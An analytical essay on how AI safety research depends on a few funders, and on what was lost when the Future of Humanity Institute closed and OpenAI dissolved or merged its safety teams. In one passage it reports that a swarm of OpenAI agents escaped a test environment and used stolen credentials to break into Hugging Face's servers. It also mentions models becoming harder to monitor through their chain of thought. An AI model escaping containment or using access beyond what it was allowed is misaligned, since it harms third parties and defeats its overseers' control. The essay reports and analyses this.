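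TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies will shrink just as the case for scrutiny becomes stronger. The argument would hold if the shares fell because of a serious accident. But if investors had merely decided that AI was less capable or less profitable than they thought, there might be less to scrutinise as well as less money for scrutiny.

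Some groups could not accept the new money. METR, which tests AI models, told Transformer (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*) that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Transformer also thought it unlikely that PauseAI or MIRI would receive much from the sale of Anthropic shares, because donors in the industry may avoid its harsher critics. (Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder, as the article discloses.) So the groups with the strictest independence rules, and those that oppose the companies outright, may find it hardest to replace Coefficient's funding with money from the new donors.

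### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one large funder, the FTX Future Fund, without warning. The fund launched in February 2022 with money mainly from Bankman-Fried, and planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. These totals include awards outside AI safety, such as $10 million to the biotechnology company HelixNano. The fund's grants to AI safety between February and August came to roughly $32 million.

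On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's whole team resigned. They told grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments.

The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes some grantees who had no funding, and others who had been paid but feared having to return the money or faced an ethical dilemma over keeping it. Grants made after about 11 August, three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy, were the most exposed to recovery by the bankruptcy estate. Having to return a grant is worse than an ordinary end to funding, because a group that has already spent the money on salaries can't get it back from its researchers.

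Grantees with other income were better placed to continue their work than independent researchers living on a single grant. Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, put on hold the instalments that the news organisation ProPublica was expecting in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica's leaders told employees that they would use other resources to continue the work.

The Future Fund was a large philanthropic funder of the field, though not the largest. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety, the Future Fund $32 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. Together they gave $117 million, and the effective number of funders was 2.1. Without the Future Fund, that number falls to 1.3. The Future Fund's collapse removed 27% of the four funders' total and left Open Philanthropy with 86% of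 the rest.

Existing donors seem to have filled part of the gap. SFF gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for 2022. Tallinn was also the main backer of Lightspeed Grants, which planned to give $5 million in its first round, and Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million that year. Donors would presumably have given some of this money anyway, and the sums don't show whether it reached the people who had lost their grants. By 2025, philanthropic funding for the field was nearly five times its 2022 level. The collapse interrupted projects and careers but did not stop the field's growth. However, Open Philanthropy was still giving, and 62% of the money would have been lost if it had failed instead.

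Donations from Anthropic employees carry less risk of clawback than FTX's did. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations made from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. Grantees could still lose instalments they had not yet received.

### What it takes to replace a funder

A funder can also stop deliberately. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals and new projects. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its closure was far gentler than the Future Fund's, because it kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants, most of it to go through Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

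New funders have more than replaced the LTFF's small grants in number. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year. There was a gap in 2025, when the LTFF had shrunk and BlueDot hadn't yet started granting at scale, though Manifund funded 144 projects that year, which must have filled part of it. Coefficient gave BlueDot a further grant in September 2026 to take over a programme for people changing careers. BlueDot therefore depends partly on Coefficient and might not survive if Coefficient stopped funding the field.

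Replacing Coefficient would be much harder. In 2026, Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, proposed testing whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if its main funder withdrew. Many grantees would fail this test. The other funders in Manifund's table together gave $157 million in 2025, slightly less than Coefficient's single grant to Resolution the following year. To keep total funding at its 2025 level without Coefficient, they would have had to give 3.6 times as much. On the 2026 forecasts, they would still have to more than double their giving.

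Small groups are easier to rescue. Several funders could take over a group that costs $500,000 a year if they thought its work was good enough. Redwood would be harder, because its November 2025 grant was more than half of what Longview directed to AI safety that year, and more than the whole budget of any funder smaller than Longview. Redwood is the leading organisation in AI control and has one leading funder, so the loss of either would put the topic at risk.

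Money isn't always sufficient, as FHI showed by closing with a grant still unspent.

### Limits on one donor's share

Some grantees limit their dependence in advance. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the funder reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. This can turn another donor's gift into a matching grant. If a group takes at most a share s of its budget from Coefficient, each dollar from elsewhere allows it to accept

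s / (1 − s)

dollars from Coefficient. With a limit of one half, a new dollar unlocks another dollar. With a limit of one fifth, it unlocks 25 cents.

A limit on one funder's share can also magnify the loss of another donor, which advocates of limits tend not to mention. For example, a group might have a budget of $10 million, get half of it from Coefficient, and limit Coefficient's share to half. If another donor withdraws $2 million, only $3 million is left from other sources, so the group can take only $3 million from Coefficient. Its budget falls to $6 million, a total loss of $4 million. A sensible group would suspend the limit for a year or two, and should probably agree on that with its funders beforehand.

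Grantees also cannot all adopt the limit at once. If every grantee had capped Coefficient's share of its funding at one half in 2025, the $157 million from other funders would have allowed Coefficient to give only $157 million of its $409 million. The field would have become less dependent on Coefficient mainly by shrinking.

Outside AI safety, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017) caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. If Coefficient stopped giving, GiveWell could keep most of its staff, but it would have much less money to direct, because Coefficient has also committed $1 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends.

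FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, draws on several funders but has not published a fixed cap on how much any one of them can give. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University among its principal supporters. The Georgetown centre has also received money from Coefficient, so even a group with varied supporters may depend on one funder both directly and indirectly.

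### Two large funders or one of double the size

Lewars preferred adding a second funder as big as Coefficient to doubling Coefficient's size. He argued that one programme officer's decision can now determine whether a grantee survives, and he recalled strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A scandal or a mistaken view at the main funder can damage everything it supports. He also doubted that one organisation could handle both $100,000 seed grants and $100 million grants well, because they need different speeds, checks and attitudes to risk.

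The 2025 figures make the comparison concrete. Both of his options add another $409 million, for a total of $975 million.

| | One funder of double size | Two equal large funders |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of funders | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Money left if one large funder stops | $157M | $566M |
| Share of total left | 16% | 58% |

If each large funder has a 5% chance of stopping in a given year, the expected loss is about $41 million under either option. With two funders, the chance that at least one stops rises to nearly 10%, but the chance of losing both falls to 0.25% if they fail independently. The case for two funders therefore depends on large losses doing disproportionate harm, which seems true for research. A field can use other donors and savings to survive the loss of two-fifths of its money more easily than the loss of five-sixths. But much of this protection would disappear if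 both funders held mostly AI shares.

The main practical objection to creating a second funder of Coefficient's size is the shortage of people who can judge grants. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 full-time-equivalent staff across all the funders, 75 of them at Coefficient. A second funder with 75 staff would need more people than all the funders other than Coefficient now employ together. It would probably recruit some of them from those funders. It would also lack Coefficient's experience and duplicate some of its overheads.

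Lewars accepted that new foundations would make worse grants at first and might poach staff, but he argued that capable people exist outside effective altruism, including many of the 260,000 or so aid professionals who had recently lost their jobs. Hiring former aid workers would help more with global health than with AI safety. They may be excellent at checking budgets and management, but few could tell a promising interpretability proposal from a weak one. His other suggestion, expanding existing medium-sized funders, fits AI safety better.

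He also argued that the existing large funders can't absorb all the new money. His rule of thumb is that a large funder can at most double its giving each year. Coefficient may be a counterexample, since Berger told Smith in September that it had already spent more than twice its total for 2025. But about half of the $2 billion it expected to give in 2026 was a one-off increase for GiveWell's charities, so it had left much of the work of choosing grants to GiveWell.

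Having more funders also requires more coordination. Two funders may each make a large grant for the same work, or each may wait for the other to fund it. Coordination can be difficult even within one organisation. SFF's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process for its 2026 round, its first with more than one funder, had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended went unfunded as a result.

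### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each act alone, whoever is most optimistic about an action decides whether it happens. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In grantmaking, it means that one enthusiastic funder is enough for a harmful project to go ahead, even if all the others saw the danger and refused.

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. If n funders judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. But having more independent funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each has a 50% chance of rejecting an unusual but valuable idea, the chance that they all reject it is 0.5ⁿ.

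| Independent funders | Harmful project finds a funder | Valuable project finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 15 | 79% | under 0.01% |

On these numbers a second funder looks worthwhile, unless the harmful projects do much more harm than the valuable ones do good. That might be the case in AI safety, where a grant could, for example, speed up a dangerous capability or publicise a method of attack, and refusing later applications would not undo the harm.

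Lewars called this objection "real and serious", but replied that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, not hundreds, and that a lone funder can make a harmful choice with no peer to dissuade it. The first reply is weak because the curse is already severe with close to fifteen fully independent funders. His point that funders can compare notes is stronger. If five funders followed the majority view, a harmful project would win support less than 1% of the time in this example.

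However, majority rule also removes the benefit of having several funders, because the unusual but valuable idea would again fail half the time, as it would with a single funder. Funders can avoid some of this by sharing information about dangers while deciding separately on merit. SFF tried something similar in 2026, when it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals but gave the panel no veto. Such a panel seems a reasonable compromise where the possible harm is serious, but unnecessary for an ordinary project whose worst outcome is a wasted year.

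Lewars disclosed that he advises major donors and manages a fund of his own, so he would gain if donors took his advice. The arithmetic for a second large funder doesn't depend on his motives, but his estimate of how easily new funders could hire and learn deserves more caution.

### New donors and independent judgement

Coefficient wants more funders. In an October 2025 appeal, it claimed it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. This is partly because some groups can't make good use of Good Ventures' money. For instance, a right-of-centre policy group benefits from identifiably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Good Ventures also turns down some opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding.

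The most persuasive part of the appeal is Coefficient's admission that it had been slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that AISTOF had been funding some of that work independently in the meantime. AISTOF is far smaller, with about one full-time employee and an estimated $15 million in grants in 2025, but it could act on a different judgement while the main funder caught up.

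A new donor who simply follows Coefficient's recommendations would still protect grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna lost their money or changed their minds, but wouldn't help a group whose research Coefficient had wrongly dismissed. Coefficient advises more than 20 donors on AI safety, and Transformer pointed out that its appeal for independent bets will fail if Anthropic's employees leave their decisions to Coefficient.

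The smaller funders also share people, so their judgements overlap. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The head of that programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. These connections help funders share information, which reduces the unilateralist's curse, but they also make it more likely that several funders will miss the same idea.

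Donors whose wealth is in AI shares could make their giving more dependable by selling some shares early. *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that many employees of the leading AI companies hold most of their wealth in a single stock. It cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American stocks since 1926, which found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills and that 4% accounted for the market's entire net gain. Selling early gives up possible gains, so a donor who cares only about the expected total might reasonably wait, but one who has promised three years of salaries has a stronger reason to hold that money in cash.

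Astralis comes closest to a separate source of money. It takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and it pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, with no dominant donor. It expected to raise about $100 million in 2026, or 5% of the total in Manifund's table. The German investor Jan Beckers added another European source in September, committing €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR fund. Together, Astralis and the GTR fund could keep a good number of small groups going, but they could not take over Coefficient's largest grants.

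## What happens when a centre closes or a safety team is dissolved?

When the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, it still had a major funder and unspent money, but it had lost the support of its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. OpenAI, by contrast, grew rapidly and kept hiring, but it dissolved or rearranged one safety team after another. Comparing the two cases helps to separate what disappears with an organisation from what people take to their next job.

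### The Future of Humanity Institute

Much of the public information about FHI's last years comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, warns that the account is neither complete nor unbiased.

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project funded by James Martin. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. These researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics because academic funders would pay for them. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Counting the private donors as one funder, the effective number of funders was 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the whole field in 2025.

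FHI found it much easier to raise money after the success of *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the Faculty's history. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors. If each staff member cost £100,000 a year including overheads, the 2018 grant could have paid for all of them for more than three years. Much of it remained unspent, however, because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped hiring altogether.

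The Faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. By Sandberg's account, the institute's fast, informal way of working had long clashed with the university's rules. One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, a serious handicap for an institute that wanted to combine disciplines.

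FHI's own employment policy helped turn the hiring freeze into a slow closure. It hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, so it depended on constant recruitment. If all 40 staff had been on their first contracts and the usual share had stayed, a freeze would have left 12 people within three years. The actual decline was certainly different, since some people were already on later contracts and others would have left early once they saw no future there.

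FHI lost lead researchers and much of its junior cohort. By 2022 it could no longer update its website. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom then resigned from Oxford, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Most of the damage came before the closure, so anyone measuring the effect of the loss should probably start in 2020.

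FHI had replaced its main funder, moving from Martin's school to Open Philanthropy, but it never replaced Oxford as its host. One reason may be that Oxford gave it respectability as well as a payroll. In a 2018 poem about the institute, Bostrom wrote that its "unusual proclivities" were "shielded from ridicule" there. Few other hosts could have given a small group with strange interests the same protection.

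### Why the host withdrew

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, "after such consideration", to close the institute. The university acknowledged FHI's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. *Daily Nous*, a philosophy news site, obtained a similar statement and remarked in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that it did little to explain the decision.

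Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, noted that the philosopher William MacAskill, who was closely linked to FHI, was a friend of Sam Bankman-Fried. That connection can't explain why the freeze began in 2020, because FTX didn't collapse until November 2022. It might have made the Faculty less willing to lift the freeze, but Oxford has not said so.

Sandberg accepts part of the blame on the institute's behalf. He says FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty, made several serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions make his account more believable, although the Faculty might describe the same events very differently. A philosophy faculty could plausibly have wanted to slow down a fast-growing institute when many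 of the institute's staff were not philosophers and the Faculty had to administer their contracts.

### What outlived the institute

FHI's most successful offshoot left before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 the programme left the university to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. By McAleese's count, the centre had about as many people in 2025 as all of FHI had at its peak. An earlier offshoot was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its founding executive director.

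Individual researchers also took their knowledge to other organisations. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Jan Leike working on technical AI safety at FHI in 2016. Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Miles Brundage, the first author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that FHI lists among its key papers, later led AGI Readiness at OpenAI. OpenAI has since dissolved both teams, so some of the knowledge from FHI has had to move at least twice.

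In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute was optimistic about its legacy, saying that AI labs, government agencies, non-profits and academic centres now pursue topics that once had only a precarious place in one philosophy department. This is true of AI safety and AI governance. Researchers in both fields had other employers and funders well before the institute closed in 2024, and work in both continued afterwards.

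The loss is greater for topics that nobody else had yet adopted. FHI would pick a neglected question, show that progress on it was possible, attract other people to it and then move on to the next one. In its last years it was starting work on digital minds, which covers what AI sentience would mean for ethics and policy. FHI's closure therefore set back future topics more than existing ones, though nobody can say by how much without knowing which questions the institute would have taken up.

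FHI also ran an unusual training programme, the Research Scholars Programme, launched in 2018, which gave young researchers two years to work at the institute and learn from people in other disciplines. A MATS fellowship is far shorter and centres on one project. MATS trains far more people and may well be the better programme for someone who already knows what to work on, but it gives a newcomer much less time to find a question of their own.

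A colleague whom Sandberg quotes thought there was no template for building another FHI, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. An administrator who copied the organisational structure without them would be following a "cargo cult". Sandberg recommends long-term funding with few restrictions on topic, rather than simply large amounts of money, which fits what happened to the £13.3 million. Sandberg also takes some comfort in the fact that FHI did not lose its mission and carry on consuming resources, as organisations sometimes do. That is a fair point about institutes in general, but it is a weaker argument for closing FHI, which had not run out of ideas or of people who wanted to work there.

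A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. GPI shared a building with FHI and studied how to identify and address the world's most pressing problems, mainly through philosophy and economics. According to its own closure notice, GPI had held 20 academic workshops and run a programme for economists who had not yet started a doctorate. The notice lists 14 placements for the programme's alumni, at universities including Stanford, Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics.

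Those careers can continue without GPI, but its research is in a weaker position. According to the notice, "a community of interested researchers" is expected to carry on many of its threads. Such a community does not employ anyone, and an economist at Chicago will win tenure for work that other economists value, which may not be global priorities research. GPI left behind well-placed individuals, while FHI left at least one organisation that can hire people to continue its work. The two closures may have had different causes, but one university lost both centres in little more than a year.

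### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work at least five times since 2024. Several of the teams had "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their name or remit. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

| Team | Main job | What happened | Where the people and work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more capable than people | Dissolved, May 2024 | Both leaders left the company; some staff did similar work on other teams |
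| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Disbanded, October 2024 | Economists moved to the chief economist; others joined various teams; some projects went to Mission Alignment |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Disbanded, by February 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Aligning models and testing them for danger | Placed under the head of research and safety, July 2026 | The team's head left; the safety teams continued |
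| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Split by subject, July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Separate leaders for each type of risk |

OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023, promising it 20% of the company's computing power and aiming to make superintelligent systems safe within four years. Its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, cites later Fortune reporting that the team never received the promised computing power. Superalignment, like FHI, nominally had large resources that it could not use.

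More people left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one critic's estimate, but it is plausible, since Goldman names ten people who left, including Leike and Sutskever, and Kokotajlo himself would be the eleventh.

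OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, the share of staff working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%.

Turnover at OpenAI was generally high. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only 5 of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in October 2024, though it may have counted some people twice. That is a loss of about 30% of the remaining group each year over five years. The AGI safety staff shrank by nearly half in well under a year, so ordinary turnover can't explain all of that decline.

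Olson counted about 200 safety-oriented staff at OpenAI in 2026, using a much looser definition than Kokotajlo's. On headcount alone, OpenAI appears to have more than made up for its losses of 2024, but headcount doesn't show whether the new staff know what the old ones had tried.

### Where people went and what became of their projects

Many of the people who left OpenAI stayed in AI. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved six months later to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November 2024 and also joined Thinking Machines, Obsolete reported. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which has published almost nothing. Brundage left to do independent policy work, partly because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become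 too much".

The field therefore kept most of these people, but other researchers can't always use what they know. Brundage could publish more freely after leaving, which made it easier for others to learn from him, while Sutskever probably became harder to learn from.

Unfinished projects are harder to trace than people. When OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, Brundage told colleagues that he was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some of its projects to the new Mission Alignment team. The economic research group moved under the company's chief economist, and the rest of the staff joined other teams. This handover was relatively careful because the departing leader was still there to explain the work.

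OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given its leader, Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". Achiam then left OpenAI in July 2026. By then, any project that began under Brundage and moved to Mission Alignment had lost two teams and two leaders. Anyone who took it over next would have had nobody from those teams to ask about it, unless some of the junior staff were still at the company.

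Some Superalignment research was more likely to continue. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had joined teams where they could work on similar projects. Goldman notes that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models, including ways to stop them from writing malware. A company has an obvious commercial reason to continue such work. Research that only matters for much more capable future systems has no product team to adopt it, so it is probably the first to be cut in a reorganisation.

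### Integration or independence

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of safety systems, left OpenAI as the company merged its safety and research organisations. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

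Chen's argument is strong. A separate team that sees a model shortly before launch can ask for extra safeguards or a delay, but by then the company has spent the money and made its basic design choices. A safety researcher who works alongside the model's developers can object while the design is still easy to change. They also learn things about how the system works that an outsider can't learn from test results.

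Critics reply that safety staff who report to the head of research have less independence and less power to delay a launch than staff who report separately. The head of research is then responsible both for making progress quickly and for deciding whether it is safe.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, summarised the report and argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

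The two sides largely agree that senior staff in different groups are responsible for different risks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this still counts as a team. By OpenAI's own description, Jain has an overview of all the risks, but Jain had taken over the safety systems role only a month earlier, on an interim basis. A team of specialists who discuss every risk together can lose one member and still understand how the risks interact. If the groups are connected only through the person who oversees them, much of that understanding depends on that person.

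Dividing the work by subject also creates a risk that no team takes responsibility for problems that span several subjects. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was a cybersecurity problem, but it was also an alignment problem, because the agents were pursuing a task in a way nobody had authorised. However, the incident came before the reported split, so a dedicated Preparedness team had not been enough to prevent it.

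Suppose, as a made-up example, that a separate check before launch catches 80% of serious problems, while safety researchers inside the development team catch 90% because they see more. Replacing the separate check with the embedded researchers would halve the share of problems missed, from 20% to 10%. Keeping both would cut it to 2% if they failed independently, but only to about 7% if pressure to launch also stopped both from reporting problems in 5% of cases.

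Chen's view that embedded researchers are better than a late check is compatible with the critics' view that removing the late check is a mistake. The sensible arrangement is to have both, with the late check done by people who report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

Events since the merger don't settle the matter. By early October OpenAI had cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Safety concerns could evidently still stop a launch under the new structure. But the company was under intense outside scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and it might have made the same decisions under the old structure.

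### The departures of 2026

Others left OpenAI besides Heidecke and Achiam. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in August after less than a year there. Around the start of October the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. David Robinson, who worked on the safety team's transparency, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October.

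These seven people are roughly 3.5% of the 200 safety staff in Olson's count, but their roles suggest a larger loss than that share does. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. The framework and the reports still exist, but OpenAI may have lost Robinson's memory of why the drafters drew the framework's lines where they did and which alternatives they rejected. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which by his own account made him one of its longest-serving employees.

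David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay, he argued that AI companies should become more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

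OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reasons. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms at the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge which side is right.

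The letter describes the work that the dismissals interrupted in unusual detail. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR had published its report in late August, so that work was not lost. He had also been investigating why the company's newer models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Another researcher can continue that investigation if Korbak's notes and results are good enough.

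Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, so at least one other person presumably knows how to run it. Balesni's project looks the hardest to replace. He was coordinating an effort to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, and this effort depended on his contacts at other companies and their trust in him. His managers and some board members knew about it, so OpenAI could appoint a successor, but that person would have to rebuild those relationships. People at other companies may also be more careful about talking to OpenAI staff after seeing what happened.

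Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. So far that has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. This is a pilot, and its value depends largely on what the assessors can see and publish. But if it continues, four organisations outside OpenAI's chain of command will retain some knowledge of its safety work after the next reorganisation. They could also provide some of the independence that critics of the July merger thought was missing.

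They also feared that the dismissals would discourage the remaining staff from speaking, which is harder to check. If they were right, the field also lost access to some of the knowledge of researchers who stayed but stopped discussing problems with outside experts. Headcounts would not show this loss.

### What a closure destroys and what it only moves

FHI's researchers could continue most of their work with little interruption after leaving Oxford, because their papers were public and philosophers and policy researchers need little equipment. But the closure ended a workplace that employed people to study questions no other department recognised, and where they met colleagues from other disciplines every day. Former staff can't recreate that individually, even in good jobs.

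When a company dissolves a safety team, it usually keeps the resources to build another. OpenAI still has the computers, the models and the money for salaries, and it could form a new Superalignment team within weeks if its leaders wanted one. The dissolved team's research is at greater risk. Researchers who leave lose access to unreleased models, internal code and records of failed experiments. The remaining staff keep these but may not know how to interpret them, in which case neither group has everything needed to resume the project.

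Secrecy makes it harder to preserve what a dissolved team knew. In 2024, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an exit agreement revealed that, since at least 2019, OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to accept lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, often most of what they had earned. Such terms could stop a researcher from telling a new employer why an approach had failed, which papers rarely explain. Ordinary confidentiality rules have a similar but milder effect. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research about the risks of AGI while still at the company, and unpublished work leaves no public record when its team is dissolved.

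The speed of a closure also affects whether a team can stay together. FHI declined over four years, which gave its governance team time to leave as a group and keep its shared habits and working relationships. Superalignment ended within days of its leaders' resignations, and its members scattered to several companies and teams. In a slow decline, the people with the best offers tend to leave first, but a funder who notices early can still help a whole team to move. The time to do that for FHI was 2020, when the freeze began and most of the staff were still there.

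## What happens to a field when a leading scientist is lost?

We know where people went after the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Superalignment team at OpenAI closed, but not how much research the field lost, because nobody knows what either group would have gone on to produce. Economists can estimate the effect of losing an individual scientist by measuring what happens to other people's work after a leading scientist dies.

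### Why sudden deaths are informative

A fatal heart attack, unlike a resignation, has nothing to do with how the research was going. It also gives collaborators no time to prepare, whereas a scientist with a long illness can finish papers and hand over a laboratory.

Simply comparing collaborators' output before and after a scientist's death can mislead, because scientists' output rises and falls over a career anyway. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences. They match the dead scientist's collaborators with similar scientists whose collaborator lived, measure how much each group's output changed over the same years, and subtract one change from the other.

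*Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) shows why the subtraction matters, using figures on the co-authors of 35 star immunologists who were both highly productive and unusually helpful to others. Output is the number of papers a co-author publishes each year without the star, with each paper weighted by the average number of citations to articles in its journal.

| Co-authors of | Before the death | After | Change |
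|---|---|---|---|
| Stars who died | 8.26 | 11.25 | +2.99 |
| Matched scientists who lived | 8.26 | 13.94 | +5.68 |
| Difference | 0.00 | −2.69 | −2.69 |

After a star died, their co-authors' output rose by 2.99, while the matched group's rose by 5.68 over the same period. The estimated effect of the death is therefore 2.99 − 5.68 = −2.69, a loss of about 19% of the output that these co-authors would otherwise have reached. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this loss because the co-authors' output still rose.

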